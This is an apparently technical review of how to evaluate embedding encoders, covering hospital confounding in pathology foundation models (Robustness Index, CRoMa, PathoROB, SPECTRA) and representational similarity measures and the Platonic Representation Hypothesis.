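Suppose an anchor has ten neighbours, of which six are SS, one is SO and three are OS. The ratio is 7 / 9 = 0.78 and the proportion is 1 / 4 = 0.25. Biology and centre balance when there are equal numbers of SO and OS neighbours, which gives a ratio of 1 and a proportion of 0.5. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the centre dominates if the score is a ratio, but that biology dominates if it is a proportion. SS neighbours pull the ratio towards 1 but don't affect the proportion. From here on, "the index" means the proportion.

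De Jong and colleagues also examined patches to which a k-NN probe gave the wrong cancer type, and the neighbours that had voted for that type. If the centre had no influence, one in five of those neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2, the closest ones came from that centre in more than 95% of cases. For this encoder, then, most errors of a k-NN probe come from patches that look alike because the same laboratory prepared them.

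### PathoROB and its repairs

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built PathoROB to measure this problem on more encoders and more tissue. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, it tests 20 encoders on four datasets with about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The datasets are balanced, so a patch's centre doesn't help predict its class. This removes an ambiguity in the heart-signal results, where differences between datasets could partly reflect different diseases.

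A linear probe could identify the centre with 88% to 98% accuracy, depending on the encoder. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Encoders trained on both images and text also did well.

The team then trained probes on data in which hospital and class were correlated. In one case, the probe confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue.

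Kömen and colleagues tried two corrections that do not change the encoder's weights. Stain normalisation recolours the images to match a reference slide, and batch correction adjusts the embeddings of each centre. BIFOLD reports that such corrections reduce the errors substantially but do not eliminate them, and Ebbert and Della Corte note that even combining the two did not remove the loss of accuracy.

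The two-hospital example suggests one reason why. A simple batch correction subtracts each hospital's average embedding. If each hospital has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the averages are (0, h) and (0, −h), so subtraction removes the hospital difference and leaves ill patients at (1, 0) and healthy ones at (−1, 0). If every ill patient comes from hospital B and every healthy one from hospital A, the averages are (1, h) and (−1, −h). Subtraction then moves every patient to (0, 0), removing the disease signal along with the hospital difference. Practical methods are more refined, but none can identify from such data alone which part of the difference is technical.

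### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues have three objections to the Robustness Index. It counts neighbours regardless of distance. It pools the counts into one number, so it can't show which patches are at risk. And it leaves out every patch with no SO or OS neighbours among its k nearest.

The last objection is strongest on Camelyon, where only 10% to 46% of the patches count towards the index, depending on the encoder. PathoROB chooses k by how well a k-NN probe recovers the biology, and on Camelyon this gives k = 11. With so few neighbours, between 86% and 93% of them are SS. The first SO or OS neighbour typically appears at about rank 149 of 20,400. In the two-hospital example with a hundred recordings near each corner, the index would be undefined (0 / 0).

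Their alternative is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), which they calculate as follows:

1. For each anchor, set aside all patches from the same slide, because near-duplicates would distort the result.
2. Find the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, however far away they are.
3. Average the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to each group of five. Call the averages d(SO) and d(OS).
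4. Divide the difference by the sum: CRoMa = (d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO)).

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if patches with the same biology from other centres are closer to the patch, and negative if patches with different biology from the same centre are closer. The encoder's score is the median over all patches. Because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two distances, spreading all the embeddings further apart by the same factor does not change the score.

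In the two-hospital example, each patient has only one SO and one OS neighbour, so no averaging is needed. For the ill patient at hospital B, at (1, h), the SO neighbour is the ill patient at A, at (1, −h), and the OS neighbour is the healthy patient at B, at (−1, h).

| | h = 0.2 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| d(SO) | 1 − 0.96 / 1.04 = 0.08 | 1 + 24 / 26 = 1.92 |
| d(OS) | 1 + 0.96 / 1.04 = 1.92 | 1 − 24 / 26 = 0.08 |
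| CRoMa | +0.92 | −0.92 |

The other three patients get the same values. In general, the margin is (1 − h²) / (1 + h²). The probe trained on confounded data gave an ill patient at hospital A a score of 1 − h², which always has the same sign as the margin. In this idealised case, the probe therefore fails exactly when the margin is negative.

The objections affect individual encoders' scores more than their ranking. Grisi and colleagues first tried weighting the neighbours in the index by distance, which changed no encoder's Camelyon score by more than 0.07 and left the ranking almost the same. CRoMa makes a larger change, but its ranking has a correlation of 0.95 with the index's on Camelyon. On the two other PathoROB datasets they used, where far more patches count towards the index, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.93.

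Some encoders look different, though. Midnight-12k has an index of 0.48 on Camelyon, just on the hospital side of the break-even point, but its median margin is +0.11. Its index uses only 20% of the patches.

### The same accuracy, opposite margins

On Camelyon, k-NN probes predict tumour status very well from almost every encoder's embeddings, and they can also predict the hospital from almost all of them. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy on both tasks, and the robustness scores, for some of the 20 encoders.

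| Encoder | Tumour status | Hospital | Index | Median CRoMa | Patches at or below 0 | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
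| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |

CONCH and Hibou-L both recover tumour status with an accuracy of 0.971, but their median margins are 0.20 and −0.44. For a typical patch in CONCH's embedding space, patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far away as patches with the same diagnosis from the other hospital. In Hibou-L's space, patches with the same diagnosis from the other hospital are 2.6 times as far away as patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital.

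All 20 encoders have some patches for which the hospital dominates. CONCH and Virchow2 have the same median, but the last two columns show that CONCH has nearly twice as many of these patches and that its worst tenth is worse.

Recommending an encoder requires an accuracy score as well as a good margin, as with the paired scores for cell data. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs rather than tissue, has a median margin of 0.05 on Camelyon, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, but its accuracy on tumour status (0.919) is lower than any of theirs.

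The sign of the margin also depends on the data. Hibou-L's median is 0.04 on TCGA-4x4, which has four cancer types from four centres in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection. It is 0.11 on Tolkach-ESCA, which has six classes of oesophageal tissue. A positive margin on one dataset therefore doesn't mean that biology will dominate on another. The ranking of the encoders is more stable, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the datasets.

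Midnight-12k is the main exception, ranking seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two. Its developers trained it entirely on TCGA slides. Grisi and colleagues checked whether this explained its lead by scoring TCGA patches separately from those of other sources. The TCGA patches raised its margin more than any other encoder's, but it still led without them.

The choice of biological label matters too. Grisi and colleagues tested four encoders that produce one embedding per slide on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. When the label was cancer or benign, the medians ranged from −0.41 to 0.26. With a larger set of biopsies and six grades of disease, all four medians were negative. Grades differ less from each other than cancer does from benign tissue, so a hospital effect of the same size would more easily outweigh the differences between grades. The two sets of biopsies also differ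 in other ways, so the finer labels may not fully explain the change in medians.

### Engineering a shortcut

To find out whether the margin predicts errors, Grisi and colleagues used a test from PathoROB that creates a shortcut on purpose. They trained linear probes on a series of training sets in which hospital and diagnosis coincide more and more. The total number of patches, the share of each diagnosis and the share of each hospital stay the same throughout. Only the combinations change, as in this example with 400 patches:

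| Strength of the link (V) | Tumour, hospital A | Tumour, hospital B | Normal, hospital A | Normal, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

V is Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 0 when two labels are independent and 1 when one determines the other. The test sets are always balanced, so a probe that relies on the hospital loses accuracy as V rises.

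PathoROB reports this loss as a percentage of the original accuracy, which can mislead. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% are both losses of about 17%. On a yes-or-no question, however, the first probe has lost all of its advantage over guessing, while the second has lost 35% of it. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured the loss of accuracy above chance and averaged it over the range of V. They then correlated each encoder's resistance to this loss with its robustness scores.

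| Test patches | Predictor | Camelyon | TCGA-4x4 | Tolkach-ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same centres as in training | CRoMa | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Same centres as in training | Robustness Index | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Unseen centres | CRoMa | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unseen centres | Robustness Index | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The first two rows show that the mechanism in the two-hospital example also operates in real embeddings. They are weaker evidence that the margin can predict failure at a new hospital, because on Camelyon and TCGA-4x4 the researchers calculated it on the same patches they used to test the probes.

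The results on unseen centres are more relevant to a new hospital. All the correlations are positive, but with 20 encoders, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The interval is probably too narrow because several of the encoders are closely related. H0-mini, for example, was trained to imitate H-optimus-0. CRoMa has no clear advantage over the older index here, despite that index's flaws.

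The test is also limited because it measures the extra damage done by a shortcut, not the probe's accuracy at the new centre. A probe on Prov-GigaPath, one of the four whole-slide encoders, was trained on perfectly balanced data but had a balanced accuracy of 0.548 on biopsies from a separate collection, where guessing gives 0.5. It had therefore failed at the new site before anyone introduced a shortcut. Its accuracy had little room to fall, and its loss of 10.7% was smaller than the 12.6% for TITAN, another of the four.

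The whole-slide results also show that a model with a better margin can lose more accuracy. PRISM had by far the best median margin, 0.26, while MOOZY's was slightly negative. Yet on the original centres, PRISM's accuracy fell by 7.8% and MOOZY's by 6.5%. On the separate collection, PRISM's fell by 8.3% while MOOZY's rose by 4.8%. Four encoders are too few to overturn the results on patches, but this is a reason not to choose between two models by their margins alone.

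### Would a simple probe for the hospital do as well?

Calculating CRoMa may be unnecessary if the aim is only to rank encoders. On Camelyon, encoders from which a k-NN probe recovers the hospital more accurately tend to have a lower median margin (correlation −0.94). Grisi and colleagues acknowledge this, and found a similar correlation for the Robustness Index (−0.95). They did not include the hospital probe among their predictors of shortcut losses, but on Camelyon it would probably have done about as well as the margin.

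This objection is weaker on the other datasets. Across the 20 encoders, the published hospital-probe scores and margins have a correlation of about −0.75 on TCGA-4x4 and −0.86 on Tolkach-ESCA. This is probably because the margin depends on both the biological signal and the hospital signal, and a hospital probe measures only the hospital signal. On Camelyon, the biological class can be predicted almost perfectly from every encoder's embeddings, so the hospital signal is nearly all that varies. On TCGA-4x4, the accuracy for cancer type ranges from 0.64 to 0.88. The centre is easier to predict from GenBio-PathFM's embeddings than from those of 11 other encoders on this dataset, but cancer type can also be predicted well from them, and GenBio-PathFM has the second-highest margin.

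Ebbert and Della Corte found a sharper example of why the test has to include the biological signal. They compared seven encoders on nine prostate slides from nine patients, with the slide as the confounder instead of the hospital. One probe predicted which slide a patch came from, and another distinguished benign tissue from different patterns of cancer. The slide probe was most accurate (90%) on embeddings from HistoEncoder, which its developers trained on prostate tissue. HistoEncoder also gave the best tissue classification on slides the probe had not seen (60%). Virchow2's accuracies were 81% for the slide and 47% for tissue on unseen slides. A user who relied only on the slide probe would have rejected the best encoder for this task. Nine slides from one institution are too few for a general conclusion, and part of what identifies a slide is the patient's own tissue.

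Unlike the two probes, CRoMa gives a margin for every patch. A hospital could in principle look up which diagnoses or patients have the most negative margins and collect more training slides of that kind. Grisi and colleagues propose this use but haven't yet tested it.

All of these measures require someone to label the confounder, so they would miss an effect that nobody recorded, such as a change of staining fluid halfway through a study. The label "centre" also combines the effects of the scanner, the stain and the local patients, so a poor margin doesn't show which of them is responsible. To include a new hospital in the calculation, researchers need slides from it with known diagnoses. Until they have those, they have to assume that the new hospital will differ from the old ones in much the same way as the old ones differ from each other.

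### Evidence from other tasks

Other studies have compared robustness scores with ordinary diagnostic accuracy, where the relation is weaker. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) scored eight encoders on 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour from two Spanish hospitals. Its measure is a silhouette score computed on a two-dimensional map of the slides, with the hospitals as the classes. The measure needs no diagnoses, and its absolute correlation with the original Robustness Index was 0.89.

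It explained less of the variance in accuracy: 43% with a classifier that compares each slide to the average slide of each tumour type, and 35% with one that learns which patches to attend to. The difference fits the earlier point that dominance matters most when no trained probe corrects for it. GPFM, for instance, reached a balanced accuracy of 81% with the trained classifier and 62% with the simple one. However, the classifiers learned from both hospitals, so this experiment doesn't show how well they would work at a third.

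An encoder can also have a very low index and still cope well with altered images. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) trained linear probes on 12 pathology encoders and then changed the test images with noise, blur, compression and different stain colours. Phikon-v2 was consistently among the four most robust encoders, although its index on Camelyon is close to zero. These results are compatible because the alterations in this test had no connection to the diagnosis during training, so the probe had no shortcut to learn.

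Yajnik and colleagues also held out whole clusters of similar patches, so that each probe had to classify tissue unlike its training data. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-optimus encoders lost about 0.07 on average, and earlier or smaller encoders, such as those in the Phikon and Hibou families, lost more. This ranking is closer to the Robustness Index ranking, perhaps because dissimilar clusters partly reflect different laboratories.

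Some failures don't show up in the AUROC. When Thiringer and colleagues scanned the same slides on different devices, the AUROC stayed largely stable but the predicted probabilities shifted, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). A fixed threshold for treatment would therefore select different patients depending on the scanner.

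### Can fine-tuning remove the hospital?

If the problem lies in the embeddings, developers can try to change the encoder. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains, and compared each with its original version.

| Average over ten encoders | Before | After | Encoders that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Index | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 |
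| Predicting gene activity (correlation) | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 |
| 63 whole-slide tasks (score out of 100) | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 |
| Patch classification, linear probe (F1, out of 100) | 83.2 | 83.3 | 6 |

The index rose for every encoder, with the largest increase for Phikon-v2, from 0.47 to 0.81. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2's clusters now matched tumour status (0.67) instead of the five hospitals (0.01). None of these hospitals had supplied slides for the fine-tuning.

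Filiot and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between robustness and performance. On average, their figures support this, but some encoders got slightly worse. The linear-probe score fell by 1.1 points for H0-mini and 0.8 for UNI2-h. They also report a 43% gain in overall performance, but they calculated it from the encoders' ranks, so it sounds much larger than the change in the scores in their table. Their paper does not explain how they did the fine-tuning, so other researchers can't repeat it.

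*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes an open method, SPECTRA, which uses the PLISM slides. At each step, the encoder receives 900 patches of tissue, each under two combinations of stain and scanner. For each patch, it must find the same tissue among the 900 candidates under the other combination. The candidates all share one stain and scanner, so neither can help it find the match. The number of weights trained is less than 5% of the number in the encoder, and the method needs no diagnoses. It also avoids the weakness of subtracting averages, because it compares the same tissue under different conditions instead of different patients at different hospitals.

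SPECTRA raised the index of all seven encoders tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. Every encoder also had higher average accuracy across 38 whole-slide tasks and predicted gene activity better, although one encoder's gain in predicting gene activity was within the variation between training runs. Four encoders became less well calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely.

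The largest loss was on a set of TCGA patches, where scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each code for the source of a slide stands for one hospital and one type of cancer, so recognising the source is enough to identify the cancer type. A more robust encoder should lose that advantage, so the old scores may have been too high. The fine-tuning may also have removed some useful biological information. The gains on the 38 whole-slide tasks, which use a different collection, make the first explanation more likely, but the experiments can't separate the two.

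The index is no longer an independent check on SPECTRA, because SPECTRA's developers used it to decide when to stop training. Among encoders that nobody had tuned for robustness, those with a higher index had smaller losses from an engineered shortcut. Neither SPECTRA's developers nor Filiot and colleagues repeated the shortcut test on the fine-tuned encoders, so it is unknown whether the same holds after fine-tuning has raised the index to 0.9.

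## Do embeddings agree with expert knowledge and with other models?

A diagnosis or hospital label divides items into groups, but it doesn't show how close the groups should be. Experts often know how close they should be. A psychiatrist, for example, can list the symptoms that two disorders share. Tests of representational agreement, often called alignment, compare the whole pattern of similarities among items in an embedding space with the pattern in a reference, which can come from experts or another model.

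### Three measures of agreement

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It starts with the dissimilarity d of every pair of items in each of two spaces, X and Y, and correlates the two lists:

RSA = rank correlation of d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j) over all pairs of items i and j

A rank correlation uses only the order of the dissimilarities, so RSA doesn't depend on how much larger one is than another.

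Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) does depend on size. After subtracting the average embedding in each space, let K(i, j) be the product of the embeddings of items i and j in the first space (multiplied entry by entry and added up), and let L(i, j) be the same product in the second space. Then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

CKA lies between 0 and 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a space doesn't change it, but stretching a single coordinate does. The largest products dominate the sums, so directions with little variance hardly affect the score. The second space can also be a label or a list of hand-made features, as in some tests of network-traffic encoders.

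The third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces:

agreement = average over items i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of item i in space X. The score doesn't depend on distances, on the order of the neighbours or on anything beyond the k-th neighbour.

The measured agreement can depend entirely on k. For the four recordings in the two-hospital example, the encoders with h = 0.2 and h = 5 have an agreement of 0 when k = 1, because a recording's nearest neighbour shares its diagnosis in the first space and its hospital in the second. When k = 2 their agreement is 1, because each recording has the same two nearest neighbours in both spaces, only in opposite order.

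### Low agreement with a perfect probe

To compare an encoder with the disease label, code the label as +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. L(i, j) is then 1 if two patients have the same diagnosis and −1 if they don't. K(i, j) is the sum of this same disease term and a hospital term, which is h² for two recordings from one hospital and −h² otherwise. Over the 16 combinations of i and j, the hospital terms cancel out of Σ K L, which leaves 16. The sum of K² is 16(1 + h⁴) and the sum of L² is 16, so

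CKA = 16 / √(16(1 + h⁴) × 16) = 1 / √(1 + h⁴)

| | h = 0.2 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with the disease label | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| CKA with the hospital label | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| RSA with the disease label | 0.87 | 0 |
| RSA with the hospital label | 0 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for the disease, balanced data | 100% | 100% |

(RSA can't reach 1 here because the label has only two values, while the distances have three.)

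A CKA of 0.04 therefore means that the disease accounts for little of the variation in the embeddings, though they may still encode it. The measures also differ in how gradually they change. RSA stays at 0.87 for every h between 0 and 1, because the order of the distances doesn't change, while CKA falls steadily from 1 to 0.71.

High agreement can be just as misleading. If we delete the disease coordinate from the h = 5 encoder, a probe can only guess the diagnosis, yet the CKA between the old and new embeddings is h² / √(1 + h⁴), which is 0.999. In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt used this kind of case to test whether similarity measures react to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They found different weaknesses in each of the popular measures. In ReSi, a later benchmark covering images, text and graphs, no similarity measure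 was best throughout.

More basically, how closely a model's embeddings agree with another's doesn't determine what the model does. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives each patient the same prediction on the h = 0.2 and h = 5 encoders, yet the CKA between the two encoders is 0.08. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on a single encoder use the same embeddings, but one predicts the disease and the other the hospital. Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe proved in 2025 that two-layer linear networks can likewise compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations. They found that the task constrains the representation if the network also has to tolerate noise in its weights, so similar embeddings may reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared function.

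### Outliers and chance

One unusual item can dominate CKA. Suppose one encoder outputs only the diagnosis (1 or −1) and another outputs only the hospital (1 or −1). On the four recordings, their CKA is 0. If both encoders place a fifth recording, made with a loose electrode, at 20, their CKA rises to 0.98, although their outputs for the other four are still uncorrelated. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues analysed this sensitivity in general and showed that researchers can change a network's CKA considerably without much effect on its behaviour.

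Small samples also inflate CKA, which is harder to notice. If two encoders produce 512 independent random numbers for each input, their CKA should ideally be 0. With n inputs and d coordinates, it is roughly d / (n + d), which is 0.34 for 1,000 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. Real embeddings have uneven variance, so the participation ratio replaces d in this estimate. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours is k / (n − 1) regardless of the embeddings' dimension, which gives 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,000 inputs.

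Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe this effect and a second one from network depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If each network has 30 layers, the reported score is the highest of 900, so it is high partly by chance.

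Their correction works for any measure. They shuffle the items in one space, so that each embedding is paired with the wrong item, and recompute the score hundreds of times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the calibrated score is (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if that is negative. A raw CKA of 0.40 with τ = 0.34 becomes 0.09. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the maximum in every shuffled version too. For CKA, the calibrated scores closely match those from a formula that Alex Murphy and colleagues had derived specifically to remove its bias.

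### Agreement with a table of symptoms

*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) compares text embeddings with expert knowledge about mental health, using posts from 28 Reddit communities. Seventeen deal with mental health topics such as depression and anxiety, and the other eleven deal with topics such as fitness, jokes and legal advice.

To build the reference, two annotators, one with a background in clinical psychology, marked which of 14 symptoms are characteristic of each community. They agreed on all but 23 of the 392 entries. The dissimilarity of two communities is the share of their combined symptoms that they don't have in common. For example, the anxiety community has five symptoms (worry, irritability, poor sleep, fatigue and poor concentration) and the ADHD community has all of these except worry, so their dissimilarity is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

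For the embedding side of the comparison, Zhu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and measured the cosine distance between the averages. They did this for two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a text encoder, before and after fine-tuning it to recognise which community a post came from.

| RSA with the symptom table | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
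| 17 mental-health communities, pretrained | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 17 mental-health communities, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| All 28 communities, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| All 28 communities, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 |

A model can score well on all 28 communities partly by separating those about mental health from the rest. The 11 communities that aren't about mental health have no symptoms in the table, so a reference that records only whether a community deals with mental health has a correlation of 0.71 with the symptom table. The smaller pretrained model does no better. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the scores on the 17 mental health communities as their main result, since this distinction can't help there.

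They also checked four rival explanations. For each, they built another table of dissimilarities between communities and calculated how much agreement with the symptoms remained after accounting for it. These are the results for the smaller pretrained model:

| Rival explanation | Its RSA with the embeddings | Remaining RSA with the symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone of the words | 0.20 | 0.68 |
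| Style, such as sentence length | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Emotional and social vocabulary | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Topics of the posts | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Controlling for topics reduces the agreement most, but a good deal remains. Zhu and colleagues measured these reductions from the 0.70 for all 28 communities, where the broad distinction between mental health and other subjects accounts for much of the agreement. They did not report the same controls for the 17 communities alone, so it is unclear how much of the 0.54 comes from symptoms and how much from people with related problems writing about related topics.

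The reference is also crude. It places the anxiety community closer to ADHD (0.2) than to health anxiety (0.33), and it gives addiction and alcoholism identical symptoms. An encoder that put anxiety next to health anxiety would agree less with the reference, even though many clinicians would prefer that placement. A score of 1 would suggest that the encoder had reproduced the reference's simplifications.

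There is only modest evidence that measuring agreement with the symptoms adds to what accuracy already shows. Fine-tuning for classification raised agreement, even though the symptoms were not used in training. The comparison covered two sizes of one model, and the larger was better at both classification (about 87% against 83%) and agreement, so the two measures never favoured different encoders.

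### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Expert tables take a lot of work to make, so an easier reference would be useful. If good models all end up with the same similarities, other models could serve as the reference. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that this is happening. It proposes that networks trained on different data, including images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

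Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring agreement between two models by how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours they shared (mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10). Models that solved more of the tasks in a separate benchmark agreed more with one another than weaker models did.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models trained without images. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and checked whether the same items were neighbours in both models' embeddings. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which means that on average 1.6 of an item's 10 neighbours were the same, compared with 0.1 of 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether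 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which limits how they can differ.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Consider a model that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In the best solution, the product of two embeddings equals, up to a constant,

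log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 4, whether the model learned from photographs or from sentences. The proof requires every event to correspond to exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues give themselves.

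### How much do vision and language models share?

Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and preferred mutual nearest neighbours, reasoning that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using their calibrated scores. The longest embeddings had eight times as many coordinates as there were items, so CKA could be high by chance. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

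Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that comparing ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items is not a very local test. In so small a collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree because there is nothing closer. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

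They therefore kept the 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection that the neighbours came from. With 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1.

Some fall is expected, because choosing the same ten items is much harder in a collection of 15 million. But two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When k grew with the collection, at one neighbour per hundred items, agreement between vision and language models remained stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

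Short captions were only part of the cause. Koepke and colleagues had a model write descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by RSA, but 83% to 92% when measured by CKA. The CKA figure is higher because CKA depends mostly on the strongest directions, and the two kinds of model agree best on the top three. This gap between measures is a practical reason to report more than one.

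The trend that better language models agree more with vision models has also weakened. On benchmarks of science questions, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, a line fitted to older models predicted the agreement of newer models less well than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues for a broader convergence than Gröger and colleagues do. CKA is global and uses the sizes of similarities, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only the identity of neighbours. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a global measure that does not compare the sizes of distances. It links all the items in each space into a single network with the smallest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree), then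 measures the share of links that the two trees have in common.

By this measure too, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the spaces. At one setting, a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to 0.39, and only about 35% of the original agreement remained for the tree and 39% for neighbours. The models therefore agree much less on distances than on which items belong together.

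The spanning tree may be less global than it seems. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This could explain why its scores correlate at 0.97 with those of mutual nearest neighbours. The study by You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, so its results don't address the objection about small collections.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, with limits that depend on their architecture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it.

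For someone choosing an encoder, the size of the collection used to measure agreement matters more than philosophical questions about agreement. A score from a thousand varied items mostly reflects categories that are easy to tell apart. A hospital searching for similar recordings needs an encoder that correctly ranks thousands of similar ones, which such a score hardly tests.

### Agreement among pathology encoders

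*THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 23 encoders for tissue images on mutual nearest neighbours as well as accuracy. On average over 12 datasets, encoders trained on ordinary photographs agreed little with those trained on tissue. Among the tissue encoders, those trained on images alone tended to agree with each other, as did those trained on images and text, with exceptions such as MUSK and TITAN.

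These results show how the encoders relate to each other, but not which is better. Marza and colleagues left agreement out of their overall ranking, which combines accuracy, calibration and resistance to deliberately altered images. That seems right, because encoders could agree simply by grouping tissue by hospital. On the Camelyon slides, Phikon-v2 and Hibou-L both place tissue from the same hospital together, whatever the diagnosis. Comparing neighbours separately for patches from the same hospital and from different hospitals would help to test whether this raises their agreement, but THUNDER doesn't do so.

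Marza and colleagues also tracked agreement between encoders while fine-tuning them on two datasets with LoRA. Agreement between encoders trained on the same task generally fell, even when they were similar at first. Fine-tuning still improved the F1 score in 10 of the 12 reported combinations of encoder and dataset, by up to 7.6 points, so models can improve while their embeddings become less alike. This doesn't contradict Huh and colleagues, because the two tasks are narrow and their argument concerns models that have to solve many tasks.

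### When models share a mistake

Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a fault. Two encoders with h = 5 have a CKA of 1 with each other but 0.04 with the disease. If nine out of ten encoders had h = 5 and the tenth had h = 0.2, the tenth would have a CKA of 0.08 with each of the others. Choosing by majority would therefore reject the only encoder that represents the disease more strongly than the hospital.

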